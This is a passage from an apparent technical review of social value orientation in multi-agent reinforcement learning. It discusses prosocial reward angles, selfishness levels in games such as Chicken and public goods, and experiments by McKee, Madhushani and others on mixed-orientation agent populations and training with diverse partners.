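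One agent has less influence in a larger group. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents on a network, where each agent chose one action to play against all its neighbours. When the other four were connected only to a central agent, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would cooperate. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect.

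Another experiment used a game in which five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each agent's effort reduces its own reward, and every agent receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. Coordination remained poor even with five prosocial agents and a high multiple. One reason is that when everyone is at the same level, an agent that raises its effort alone lowers its own reward without raising anyone else's, so no angle below 90° makes this worthwhile.

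The games with movement add an obstacle that the payoff tables leave out. In one, a stag on a 5 by 5 grid moves towards the nearest agent, hurts an agent that steps on it alone, and gives 5 points to each of two agents that step on it together. A single prosocial agent helped little here, because the agent being chased tends to run into the stag alone while still acting at random, and learns to keep away before it has experienced a successful hunt. In another game, where agents had to let plants ripen, one prosocial agent did help, because its partner could easily find by chance the ripe plants it had left. The selfish agents of Madhushani and colleagues also learned to defect in the stag hunt, even though its payoff table is evenly balanced at 0°.

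Peysakhovich and Lerer list several drawbacks of prosocial rewards. Other players can exploit a prosocial agent when the game is a social dilemma rather than a stag hunt. A partner's reward can also add noise to learning, which Wei and colleagues also observed. And if the partner can't learn to hunt, the agent would do better to be selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer used only α = 0 and α = 0.5, partly because an agent with α near 1 may learn behaviour that is bad both for itself and for the pair.

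### Two altruists in Chicken

In Chicken, for example, cooperating against a defector is better at any angle from 0° upwards, because two defectors get nothing. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 tan θ and defecting is worth 5 + 2 tan θ, so the agent should cooperate only if tan θ is at least 2, which means θ is at least 63.4°.

Two agents above this angle both cooperate and earn 3 each, a total of 6. If one of them meets a selfish agent instead, the selfish agent defects and earns 5 while the other earns 2, a total of 7. Two agents at 45°, who each value the total, also reach 7 if they settle on different actions, as do two selfish agents. The altruists produce a fairer result but a smaller total because neither will defect to take the 5 points, even though each would prefer that the other did.

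Kelley and Thibaut, whose theory supplied the idea of given and effective payoffs, warned that two people who both adopt altruism can run into problems. A game in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) shows this more clearly. Two players want to choose the same event but have different favourites. If both go to the first event, player one gets 2 and player two gets 1. If both go to the second, the payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different events, both get 0. Two pure altruists have the same conflict with the roles swapped, because each prefers the other's favourite. If each goes to the event it prefers, they miss each other and both get 0. At 45°, both events are equally good for both players, but they still have to agree on one.

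Powers and colleagues go further and argue that pure altruism is logically inconsistent unless some selfishness balances it.

### Group size

In a public goods game, each of n players decides how much of a budget to contribute. The organiser multiplies the total by k and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. A contributed point costs the contributor 1 − k/n after its share comes back, and gives every peer k/n. Contributing therefore pays when

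tan θ ≥ (n − k)/k

With k = 2, the angle is 56.3° for five players and 76.0° for ten. With 100 players it would be 88.8°.

Much of this increase comes from averaging the peers' rewards. In any large group, a contributed point gives the peers nearly k points in total, but the formula divides that benefit by n − 1. For the same reason, the angle at which an agent maximises the group's total, given by tan θ = n − 1, rises from 76.0° for five players to 83.7° for ten. Calling 45° "prosocial" is therefore a little misleading in a large group, because an agent at that angle may contribute nothing even though each point it contributes would produce two.

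The measure that Apt and Schäfer propose uses the group's total instead of the mean. They add α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define the *selfishness level* of a game as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total becomes stable. To find it, they look at every way a player could gain by leaving such an outcome, and divide the player's gain by the loss to the group. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector gains 2 while the total falls from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. The corresponding angle satisfies

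tan θ = α(n − 1)/(1 + α)

which gives 33.7° again.

The next table compares the public goods game with an n-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each cooperator gives up 1 point and gives each peer 2 points.

| Players | Public goods (k = 2): angle | Public goods: selfishness level | Prisoner's dilemma: angle | Prisoner's dilemma: selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0 | 26.6° | 1 |
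| 5 | 56.3° | 0.60 | 26.6° | 0.14 |
| 10 | 76.0° | 0.80 | 26.6° | 0.06 |

A larger group does not always require a larger angle. In this prisoner's dilemma, each peer gets the full benefit of cooperation however many peers there are, so the required angle stays the same. Cleanup is probably closer to the public goods game, because the agents divide the apples that grow after one of them cleans the river.

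Agents can still settle on a worse outcome when the selfishness level is zero. The stag hunt and Chicken tables both have a level of 0 because the outcome with the highest total is already stable among selfish players, but both games also have worse equilibria. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses a related measure, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while reward transfers still resolve the dilemma.

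### Shared resources and too much altruism

Apt and Schäfer also find games with an infinite selfishness level. One models a common resource, in which each player takes an amount x and receives x times (1 − the total taken). The group does best when the total taken is 1/2. If a player then takes slightly more, their gain is proportional to the extra amount, but the group's loss is proportional only to the square of that amount. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, so no finite α makes the best outcome stable.

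With the weighted-sum form, n identical agents settle at a total of n/(n + 1 + tan θ), so the total for five agents changes smoothly with the angle θ.

| Orientation | Total taken | Group's payoff, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.83 | 56% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 82% |
| 60° | 0.65 | 91% |
| 76.0° | 0.50 | 100% |
| 85° | 0.29 | 82% |
| 90° | 0 | 0% |

Agents at 45° recover more than half of what selfish agents waste, but they miss the best outcome. Agents reach it exactly only when tan θ = 4, which corresponds to an infinite α in Apt and Schäfer's formula. At larger angles, they take too little. Pure altruists leave the whole resource for one another, so nobody benefits from it. Guo and colleagues trained altruists in Harvest that also left many apples uneaten, but they used the target-angle form, so this calculation doesn't explain their result.

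### When altruism makes equilibria worse

Altruism can also keep a group in a bad outcome that selfish agents would leave. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied games in which the users of a facility split its cost equally. Suppose five agents share a facility that costs 10, so each pays 2, while another facility is available for 1. A selfish agent would switch and save 1, but each remaining agent would then pay 2.5 instead of 2. This loss of 0.5 in the peers' mean reward outweighs the agent's saving when tan θ is above 2, so agents with θ above 63.4° stay, even though each would pay only 0.2 if all five moved together.

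Selfish agents can also get stuck at the expensive facility, but only if it costs at most 5. Agents who care only about the group's total cost can get stuck there whatever it costs, because an agent who leaves alone always adds the cost of the second facility to that total.

Chen and colleagues describe such effects with the price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Each player minimises (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the group's, with α between 0 and 1. In cost-sharing games with n equally altruistic players, the worst-case ratio is n/(1 − α). In congestion games, where a road or machine becomes slower as more players use it, the ratio rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for complete altruists. The ratio falls with altruism in a simpler type of congestion game, where everyone picks one resource from the same list. It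 stays at 2 in a class of games about building infrastructure.

These are bounds on the worst game in each class, so a typical game may be much better. The *best* equilibrium tends to improve. In congestion games, Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost falls from 2 to 1 as α rises. Altruism makes more outcomes stable, including good ones that selfish agents would abandon for private gain and bad ones that nobody can leave without hurting others. The stable outcome a group reaches depends on where it starts and how it learns.

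*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) finds that someone who designs the rules of an institution can achieve fewer social goals when agents reason altruistically instead of selfishly. The only efficient rules that still work are those that impose one agent's wishes on everyone else. The paper calls this loss of options the "altruism tax".

Adding altruists to a selfish population can make the overall outcome worse. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) considers traffic in which some drivers choose routes to reduce everyone's delay and the rest take the fastest route for themselves. Selfish drivers can fill the roads that altruists leave free, and total congestion can end up higher than if all the drivers had been selfish. For the class of road networks Brown analyses, the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half of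 the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero or one.

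## Populations with mixed orientations: the 2020 experiments

Kelley and Thibaut's warning about pairs of altruists suggests that a group may do better when its members have different orientations. McKee and colleagues tested this in 2020. Most earlier work on learning agents in social dilemmas had given every agent the same preferences, much as some economic models use one "representative agent" to stand for everybody. McKee and colleagues trained populations with a range of angles and concluded that their members learned better and more general policies than agents in uniform populations. Their results show that pure altruists divide rewards very unequally, but it is much less clear that mixing orientations fixes this.

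### Thirty agents in groups of five

Each population had 30 agents, and each agent learned its own policy. For every episode, the training program randomly chose five agents to play 1000 steps of HarvestPatch or Cleanup, so an agent's four partners could change from one episode to the next. The program ran 100 of these games in parallel.

All the agents used the target-angle form with smoothed rewards. McKee and colleagues tuned the weights w on pure altruists and used the same weights for agents of every orientation.

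For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 homogeneous populations, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°, and 80 heterogeneous ones. The heterogeneous populations had five mean angles (15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°) and four standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°, with four random seeds for each combination. For each heterogeneous population, they drew 30 angles from a normal distribution and kept them between 0° and 90°.

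These spreads are fairly narrow. With a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, about 95% of agents fall between 60° and 90°, and almost none fall below 45°. The most altruistic mixed populations therefore contained strong and weaker altruists but practically no selfish agents.

### Returns and equality

The table gives the average results after training, with standard deviations of the returns in brackets. An equality score of 1 means all agents earn the same, and 0 means one agent earns everything.

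| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
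| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, the mixed populations at 75° earned more than three times as much as the pure altruists, but in HarvestPatch the altruists earned a third more than the best mixed populations.

Returns in HarvestPatch rose fairly steadily with the mean angle. In Cleanup they stayed near zero up to a mean angle of 45° and then rose steeply. At 60° the standard deviation of the returns is larger than the mean return, so some of those populations probably learned to keep the river clean while others failed. The equality scores for the Cleanup populations that earned almost nothing are not very informative, because there was hardly any reward to divide.

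The altruists' equality scores surprised McKee and colleagues. A score of 0.29 is what a population would get if nine or ten of its 30 agents shared all the reward and the rest got none. Collective return doesn't measure how evenly reward is distributed, so they also compared median returns, using Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two sets of populations have equal variance.

| | Mixed populations, median return | Homogeneous populations, median return | Test |
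|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 27.8 | 15.8 | t(13.7) = 4.21, p < 0.001 |
| Cleanup | 14.4 | 4.2 | t(35.9) = 2.43, p = 0.020 |

The medians also suggest that the collective returns are totals for all 30 agents rather than for a group of five. The mixed HarvestPatch populations had an average collective return of 801, which is 26.7 per agent if divided by 30 and 160 if divided by five. The median was 27.8. If the returns are totals for all 30 agents, the average altruist in HarvestPatch earned about 52 points per episode, or one every 19 steps, rather than 310. The orientation penalty would then be large compared with the reward from apples, since at a weight of 0.2 per radian, a 45° gap lasting the whole episode would subtract 157 points.

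We can roughly estimate the altruists' median reward in HarvestPatch from the other homogeneous populations. Those at 0° and 45° shared rewards almost equally, so their medians must have been close to their means of about 20 and 22. Since the medians of all 12 homogeneous populations averaged 15.8, the median altruist must have earned only about 6. The same method gives a median of about 40 for the mixed populations at 75°. So although the altruists had the higher total in HarvestPatch, most agents were much better off in the mixed populations.

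### How identical altruists split into servers and collectors

In an altruistic population, every agent prefers that its peers get the reward, and these preferences can't all be satisfied. McKee and colleagues explain the inequality as a way of resolving this conflict. Most agents end up following their orientation, serving the group by sparing apples or cleaning the river and earning little themselves. A few act against their orientation and collect the reward that the others make possible. McKee and colleagues relate this to the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent trained on a shared reward neglects its task because its peers earn the reward for it.

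The target-angle formula suggests how such a split could start:

1. Suppose five altruists with a target of 90° share the apples equally. Each has a reward angle of 45°, so each has a gap of 45°.
2. An agent that eats less than its peers reduces its gap. One that eats more increases its gap, but each further increase is smaller. If the peers' smoothed mean stays at 1, raising the agent's own smoothed reward from 0 to 1 adds 45° to the gap, going from 1 to 2 adds 18.4°, and going from 2 to 3 adds only 8.1°.
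3. An agent that already eats a lot therefore loses little by eating more, while one that eats almost nothing would lose a lot by starting. Small accidental differences early in training can grow.
4. At the extreme, one agent eats everything and has a gap of 90°, while the other four have no gap at all. The gaps add up to 90°, compared with 225° when all five share equally.

McKee and colleagues similarly describe specialized agents that got most of their effective reward either from apples or from satisfying their orientation, and rarely from both. But they inferred this split from the equality scores and did not track individual altruists through training to see when the roles formed.

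Fixed roles work poorly when the groups keep changing. If nine of the 30 agents were pure collectors, about one in seven random groups of five would have no collector, and its apples would go to waste. McKee and colleagues call this a failure to learn general policies, because the specialists keep to their roles whichever agents they are grouped with.

This may also explain why the altruists did well in HarvestPatch and poorly in Cleanup. In HarvestPatch, an agent contributes by leaving apples alone, so many altruists can preserve the patches for a few collectors. In Cleanup, the altruists have to stay at the river to clean it, and beyond a certain point another cleaner adds less than another collector would.

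When agents have different orientations, those orientations help determine which agents collect rewards, rather than chance alone. An agent with a target of 60° has no penalty when it earns 58% as much as its average peer, while an agent with a target of 85° reaches its target at 9%. If both start with nothing, the weaker altruist has an incentive to collect much more than the stronger one, so the collectors tend to be the agents penalized least for collecting. McKee and colleagues argue that the mixed populations avoided the extreme split in roughly this way.

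### What agents with larger angles did

To see how orientation affected behaviour, McKee and colleagues examined one mixed population per game, whose orientation angles had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. They recorded 100 episodes with five randomly chosen agents in each. Because they had assigned the angles at random, the angle probably caused the differences in behaviour between high-angle and low-angle agents. But the results come from only one population per game, chosen because it did well.

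In HarvestPatch, agents with larger angles were more likely to spare the last apple of a patch (p = 0.006). The researchers scored this from 0 to 1, with larger deductions for eating a last apple early in the episode, when it does more damage. If the regression uses degrees, an extra 10° raised the score by 0.065. These agents also kept further from their peers (p = 0.016). Keeping apart works as a simple convention for protecting the apples, because several agents can quickly strip a patch that one agent alone could harvest sustainably.

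In Cleanup, agents with larger angles removed more pollution, about 17 more units per episode for each extra 10° (p = 0.001). They also left for the river earlier, while they could still see apples (p < 0.001). This effect was the same size after McKee and colleagues controlled for how often each agent went to the river. A selfish agent has little reason to leave before the orchard is empty, but by then the pollution may already have stopped new apples from growing.

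Agents with larger targets also had larger reward angles, meaning that their peers earned more relative to them. The slope was 1.51 in HarvestPatch and 2.08 in Cleanup, so two agents whose targets differed by 10° had reward angles about 15° and 21° apart, respectively. Because the gaps in reward angle were larger than the gaps in target, the results suggest that the mixed populations also had servers and collectors, in a milder form.

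McKee and colleagues note that the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets prescribed. This is partly unavoidable in a group of altruists. Five agents with targets near 75° can't all reach them, because if the group's total reward is positive, at least one member must earn the average or more, and that member's reward angle can't be above 45°.

The slopes show that the less altruistic members of these mixed populations earned more than the others. This also complicates a suggestion in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022), an overview by the DeepMind team, that evolution may select for mixed orientations because mixed populations do so well. If selection acted on individual agents according to their reward, it would tend to lower the angles, so the mixture would need some form of selection between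 whole groups to survive.

### Diversity or a different mean?

McKee and colleagues attribute the higher medians to diversity, but the mixed and homogeneous populations also differed in their mean angles. The researchers trained no homogeneous populations at 60° or 75°, the means at which the mixed populations did best. The mixed population at 75° had a wider spread of angles than the pure altruists and was also 15° less altruistic on average, and either difference could explain its success.

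The formula makes the second explanation plausible. An agent with a target of 90° ideally earns nothing, while an agent with a target of 75° ideally earns 27% of its peers' average reward. So even in a population where every target is 75°, each agent has an incentive to eat some apples, which should weaken the split without any diversity in targets.

Comparing all the mixed populations with all the homogeneous ones doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, even though the mean angle averages 45° in both sets. If median return rose with the angle up to about 75° and fell again by 90°, the mixed set would have higher returns even if diversity had no effect, because two of its five populations have mean angles between 45° and 90°, where the homogeneous set has none.

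In Cleanup, nearly all of the advantage comes from this range. Populations with a mean of 75° produced 86% of the mixed set's total return, and those at 60° produced almost all the rest. The other 48 mixed populations were just as diverse but earned almost nothing, so diversity is not sufficient, and enough agents must also be willing to clean.

Only the mean of 45° appears in both sets, so it offers the one direct comparison.

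| Mean of 45° | Homogeneous (4 populations) | Mixed (16 populations) |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch, collective return | 665.9 | 764.1 |
| HarvestPatch, equality | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Cleanup, collective return | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Cleanup, equality | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The mixed populations earned 15% more in HarvestPatch, but a Welch's t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.15. In Cleanup, the difference was less than 0.2 points per agent per episode, with p ≈ 0.02 on the same test. The theory also predicts little benefit from mixing orientations at 45°, since agents at that angle can all reach their targets by sharing equally and don't need to break any symmetry.

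The four levels of spread provide another, indirect test. McKee and colleagues fitted a linear model of median return to the mean and standard deviation of the angles in the mixed populations. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a slightly higher median return when the mean angle was high, and the interaction between mean and spread was significant (β = 0.025, p = 0.030). If the angles are in degrees, going from the narrowest to the widest spread changed the median by about 8.5 points more at a mean of 75° than at 15°. The interaction was not significant in Cleanup (p = 0.30), where the mixed populations had their greatest success.

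This is the best evidence for diversity in the experiments, but it isn't strong. If there were no real effect in either game, the chance that at least one of the two interactions would reach p = 0.030 would be about 6%. Even this test included no uniform populations, because the narrowest spread was 5.6°.

Another difficulty is how McKee and colleagues chose w. They selected the weight that gave altruists the highest collective return, which can be high even when a few agents earn all of it. They noted that in some of these trial populations, certain agents earned zero or negative returns. Another weight might have given the altruists a lower collective return but a higher median return.

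Adding four homogeneous populations at 75° in each game would have largely settled the question. McKee and colleagues had already trained 92 populations per game, so this would have been a small addition.

### Identical agents that are less than fully altruistic

Later experiments confirm that agents with the same preferences often divide into unequal roles. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), six agents that shared all their rewards in Cleanup became four cleaners and two apple pickers. In another setting, each agent gave a weight of 0.2 to its own reward and 0.8 to that of its small team. Two of the teams then divided into one cleaner and one picker, and these two cleaners were enough for four pickers to collect about 600 apples each. The agents that shared all their rewards had too many cleaners and earned less.

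Wei and colleagues trained pairs of identical agents in Cleanup, and these pairs also became very unequal at the most altruistic settings. At the preferred setting, which corresponds to an angle of about 67° before the adjustment for fairness, both agents usually cleaned. Diversity of orientation can't explain either result, since the two agents had the same preferences.

This is an imperfect substitute for the missing control because the fairness term directly penalizes an unequal split. Roles can also form without altruism, since all ten pairs of selfish agents in the same experiments ended up with one cleaner and one free rider. With only two players, cleaning may be in an agent's own interest if its partner never cleans.

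More recently, Mohamed and colleagues found the same inequality in the harvesting game Commons Harvest. They report that agents with access to their peers' true rewards had the highest collective return, but almost all of the extra production went to one agent. They therefore chose their settings partly by Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' returns and so falls sharply if any agent gets almost nothing.

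### Tests with the mean held fixed

McKee, Leibo and colleagues came closest to making the missing comparison in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained two kinds of four-agent populations in HarvestPatch. In one, every agent had an angle of 45°, and in the other, the four agents had angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. Both kinds have a mean of 45°, so only the spread differs. The agents trained on 1000 different maps, with five runs for each kind of population.

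The experiments measured variation in behaviour as expected action variation, which is roughly the chance that two agents drawn from a population would choose different actions in the same situation. It was 0.37 in the mixed populations and 0.30 in the uniform ones (p = 0.0005). Agents with no social preference also scored 0.30, so giving every agent the same orientation made their behaviour no more varied than giving them none.

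Different orientations therefore produce different behaviour when the mean stays the same. The experiment doesn't show that the group benefits, because it compares these populations' behaviour but not their returns.

Another part of the same study suggests that varied behaviour alone may not help in HarvestPatch. Increasing the population from one agent to eight, without any social preferences, raised expected action variation from 0 to 0.49 but did not significantly change the average reward, which went from 191.6 to 184.2. In Overcooked, a game where two players have to coordinate to prepare soup, the same increase raised the average reward from 199.5 to 302.9. Variation from separate training histories may work differently from variation in how much agents care about one another.

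Madhushani and colleagues later trained agents with mixed orientations in other games. But they compared the variety of these agents' behaviour with that of selfish agents, so the comparison again does not separate the effect of the spread of orientations from the effect of their mean.

### Agents with different tastes

Agents can also differ in what earns them reward. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied whether such agents can agree on a convention. Their agents had no social value orientation and learned only from their own rewards, without planning ahead.

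In the game, 24 agents share a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. Each agent gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when more plants have the same colour, and agents can change the colour of unripe berries. So everyone would do best in a field of a single colour, but agents with different favourites prefer different colours, and recolouring takes time that an agent could use for eating. Agents can also use a beam to remove one another from the game for 200 steps.

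Köster and colleagues varied the starting field and the number of tastes to separate the obstacles.

| Colours at the start | Tastes among the agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Highest berry consumption |
| One | Four | Highest berry consumption, though some agents never get their favourite |
| Five | One | Lower, because agents leave the planting to others |
| Five | Four | Lowest, because the agents also compete over the colour |

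Differences in colour preference did no harm when a convention already existed. Agents that started in an all-yellow field left it yellow even if they preferred another colour. The differences caused problems when agents had to create the convention themselves. Populations with four equal groups replanted over one another's work and used the beam more.

A large group could start a convention. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, every group at first planted its own colour. The blue group and later the yellow group then began planting red, the largest group's favourite, even though they preferred their own colours. But no population that started with five colours reached a field of one colour. Once about 58% of the plants matched, agents gained too little from further planting to justify the time it took.

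One of the experiments by Köster and colleagues has a kind of control that the 2020 study of orientations lacks. They formed three groups of eight agents, each group with its own favourite colour of berry. In two groups, every agent got 3 points for a berry of that colour. In the third, the reward varied between agents from 2 to 5 points, with the same average of 3. The researchers expected the varied group to spread its colour most successfully, because the agents with the highest rewards might plant first and lead the others to follow. Over six runs, the uniform groups were generally more successful.

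Köster and colleagues contrast this with the 2020 results on orientation and suggest that specialization matters less in their game. In Cleanup, some agents have to clean while others eat, so differences between agents can help assign the roles. In the berry game, all the agents need to plant the same colour, and a group whose members care unequally about others' rewards may have too few willing to plant.

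## Learning to play with partners of diverse orientations

Training with partners of mixed orientations may also help an agent that has no social preference itself. An agent that trains with only one kind of partner can learn habits that fail with every other kind, so researchers often train agents with varied partners, hoping that any stranger they meet later will resemble one of them. Madhushani and colleagues used different social value orientations to create a varied set of partners, trained a selfish agent with them, and tested it with partners it had not met before.

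### Producing the partners

In the two-player games, a player's mix of "cooperate" and "defect" resources determines its payoff. After each interaction, both players' stocks reset to one of each resource. An episode lasts at least 1000 steps, so the same two players can meet many times.

Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents together, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The agents played half their episodes against copies of themselves and half against one another. For comparison, the researchers trained four selfish agents in the same way. The selfish agents all held the two resources in similar proportions, but among the agents with different angles, the share of cooperate resources rose with the angle in all three games.

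The result also held in Externality Mushrooms, a game for five players, where the fifth agent had an angle of 90°. A red mushroom rewards only the agent that eats it, a green one rewards everybody, and a blue one rewards everybody except the eater. An orange mushroom takes 0.1 points from the eater and has a 25% chance of destroying each red mushroom. The incentives resemble Chicken, because an agent does best by eating red mushrooms while the others eat green and blue ones, but if everybody eats red, the mushrooms run out.

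Agents with large angles ate more green and blue mushrooms, while those with small or negative angles ate red ones and some orange ones. Under the weighted sum, an agent at −15° gains slightly from its peers' losses. In a group of five, eating an orange mushroom benefits such an agent if doing so deprives its peers of about one and a half red ones, not counting the 15 steps during which the eater can't move.

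### What a selfish agent learned from them

Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents so they stopped learning, and trained a new selfish agent with them. The new agent's neural network had a memory, so the agent could respond to what a partner had done earlier in the episode. They also trained another selfish agent with the frozen selfish partners.

| Game | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Learned from mixed orientations | Learned from selfish partners |
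|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Cooperate (4, not 2) | Defect (2, not 0) | Match the partner | Always defect |
| Chicken | Defect (5, not 3) | Cooperate (2, not 0) | Do the opposite | Some of each, whatever the partner does |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect (5, not 3) | Defect (1, not 0) | Always defect | Always defect |

Training with varied partners made the clearest difference in the stag hunt. Selfish partners had all learned to defect there, so an agent trained with them never found out that cooperating with a cooperator earns more reward. In Chicken, the agent trained with varied partners also learned to adapt to its partner, but it did so by taking advantage of the generous ones.

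In the prisoner's dilemma, the partners either always cooperated or always defected, and a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with either kind. It gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, so adding generous partners only makes defection more profitable.

An agent gains from cooperating only if its partner's later behaviour depends on whether it cooperates. A tit-for-tat partner, for example, cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points and one that always defects earns 14. Partners with social value orientation angles between 14.0° and 33.7° would probably not have helped an agent learn to cooperate, because they would tend to answer defection with cooperation.

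### Scores with strangers

The strangers came from Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of games with ready-made test partners. Each two-player game had ten tests. In six of them, the stranger responded to the agent's behaviour, for example by playing tit-for-tat or by never cooperating again after one defection. Externality Mushrooms had four tests, with groups of cooperators or defectors.

For each test, Madhushani and colleagues gave the agent with the highest reward a score of 1 and the agent with the lowest a score of 0, and averaged the scores across tests. Agents trained directly with the strangers used in the tests scored between 0.90 and 1.00, and an agent acting at random scored 0. The table also includes fictitious co-play, in which an agent trains with early, half-trained and final versions of its partners.

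| Trained with | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Externality Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed orientations | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Selfish partners | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Mixed orientations, with earlier versions | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Selfish partners, with earlier versions | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| No second stage (the original selfish agents) | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |

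These results are mixed. Without earlier versions, training with partners of mixed orientations was better than training with selfish partners by 0.020 in the stag hunt and 0.007 in Externality Mushrooms, but worse in the other two games. With earlier versions, it was worse in all four. Madhushani and colleagues point out that in every game at least one of the agents with a second stage of training beat the original selfish agents, but in three of the four games the best of those agents had trained with selfish partners.

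The differences are also small given that each result comes from three training runs, and the published scores have no margins of error. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the agents with a second stage of training defected against every stranger, so their scores should have been about equal, but they ranged from 0.702 to 0.783. That spread gives some idea of how much scores can vary, and it is four times the advantage in the stag hunt. Madhushani and colleagues do not explain it.

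Part of the reason may be that an agent counted as defecting whenever it held more defect resources than cooperate resources. An agent with 60% defect resources was therefore counted the same as one with 90%, although against a pure cooperator the first earns 4.2 and the second 4.8.

The loss in Chicken is easier to understand because most of the strangers there defected more often than they cooperated. Against a partner that cooperates 40% of the time whatever the agent does, cooperating earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 2.0. The agents trained with selfish partners cooperated more with such strangers. Training with mixed orientations helped against strangers that always cooperated, but there were fewer of them.

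In Externality Mushrooms, differences in skill seem to have mattered more than differences in orientation. Adding earlier versions of the partners raised the score by 0.145 for mixed orientations and by 0.234 for selfish partners.

### Variety from other sources

Variety can also come from training more agents. In their 2022 study, McKee and colleagues found that larger populations helped agents play with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, where the partners share all their rewards, but not in HarvestPatch, the only social dilemma of the four games. The researchers trained each population on a single map, then grouped agents from different populations together. In HarvestPatch, for example, one newcomer joined five agents from another population, and the researchers recorded the newcomer's reward.

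Larger populations also did better in Capture the Flag, a contest between teams of two, where a population's rating rose from 751 with one agent to 1145 with sixteen. Population size had no significant effect in Traffic Navigation, where eight agents try to reach their goals without colliding. In the two games that showed a benefit, adding the second agent produced the largest single improvement.

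McKee and colleagues did not test their mixed-orientation populations with strangers, so it is unknown whether variety in orientation helps newcomers in HarvestPatch, where variety from population size did not.

A newcomer's reward can be a misleading measure of its skill or cooperation, as another of their experiments shows. When they varied the number of training maps, HarvestPatch newcomers earned the most if they had trained on one map and their peers on 10,000, and the least if it was the other way round. They don't explain the pattern, but a newcomer's reward in HarvestPatch depends heavily on how many apples its peers leave, so a high reward may reflect the peers' restraint.

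Results from 2026 conflict on whether more varied training partners help, even when all the agents want the same thing. In *PopGen* (2026), more varied partners raised the team's reward with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, though the gains levelled off beyond four partners. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues compared five ways of producing partners for Overcooked and found no such relationship, in a paper collected by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. The population with the most varied behaviour gave the worst results with unfamiliar partners, 0.24 on a normalized scale.

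The best result, 0.51, came from partners trained with random weights on the rewards for different sub-tasks. Of the five, this is closest to a population with mixed preferences, although the weights applied to kitchen tasks, not to other agents' rewards. The comparison probably favoured this method because the unfamiliar partners used in the test were produced in a similar way. The most varied population was also at a disadvantage because its members all started from the same pre-trained agent and differed little in skill.

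Hedayatian and colleagues also swapped the agent's partner halfway through an episode, which should hurt performance if the agent had adapted to the first partner. Performance fell most for the agent trained with randomly weighted partners. It did not fall for the agent trained with the most varied population, which suggests that this agent had learned to play the same way with everyone. When partners differ widely, learning to ignore them may be easier than learning to identify each one.

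*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that nearly all research on unfamiliar teammates assumes the whole team shares a single reward. That research is therefore of little use for understanding strangers who might exploit an agent.

### Partners that respond

Selfish agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they train with varied partners that respond to their actions. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents on games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had, and they learned to cooperate. When they trained only with another learner,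 or were told whom they were playing, they ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to three steps:

1. The random strategies differ so much that an agent learns to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it.
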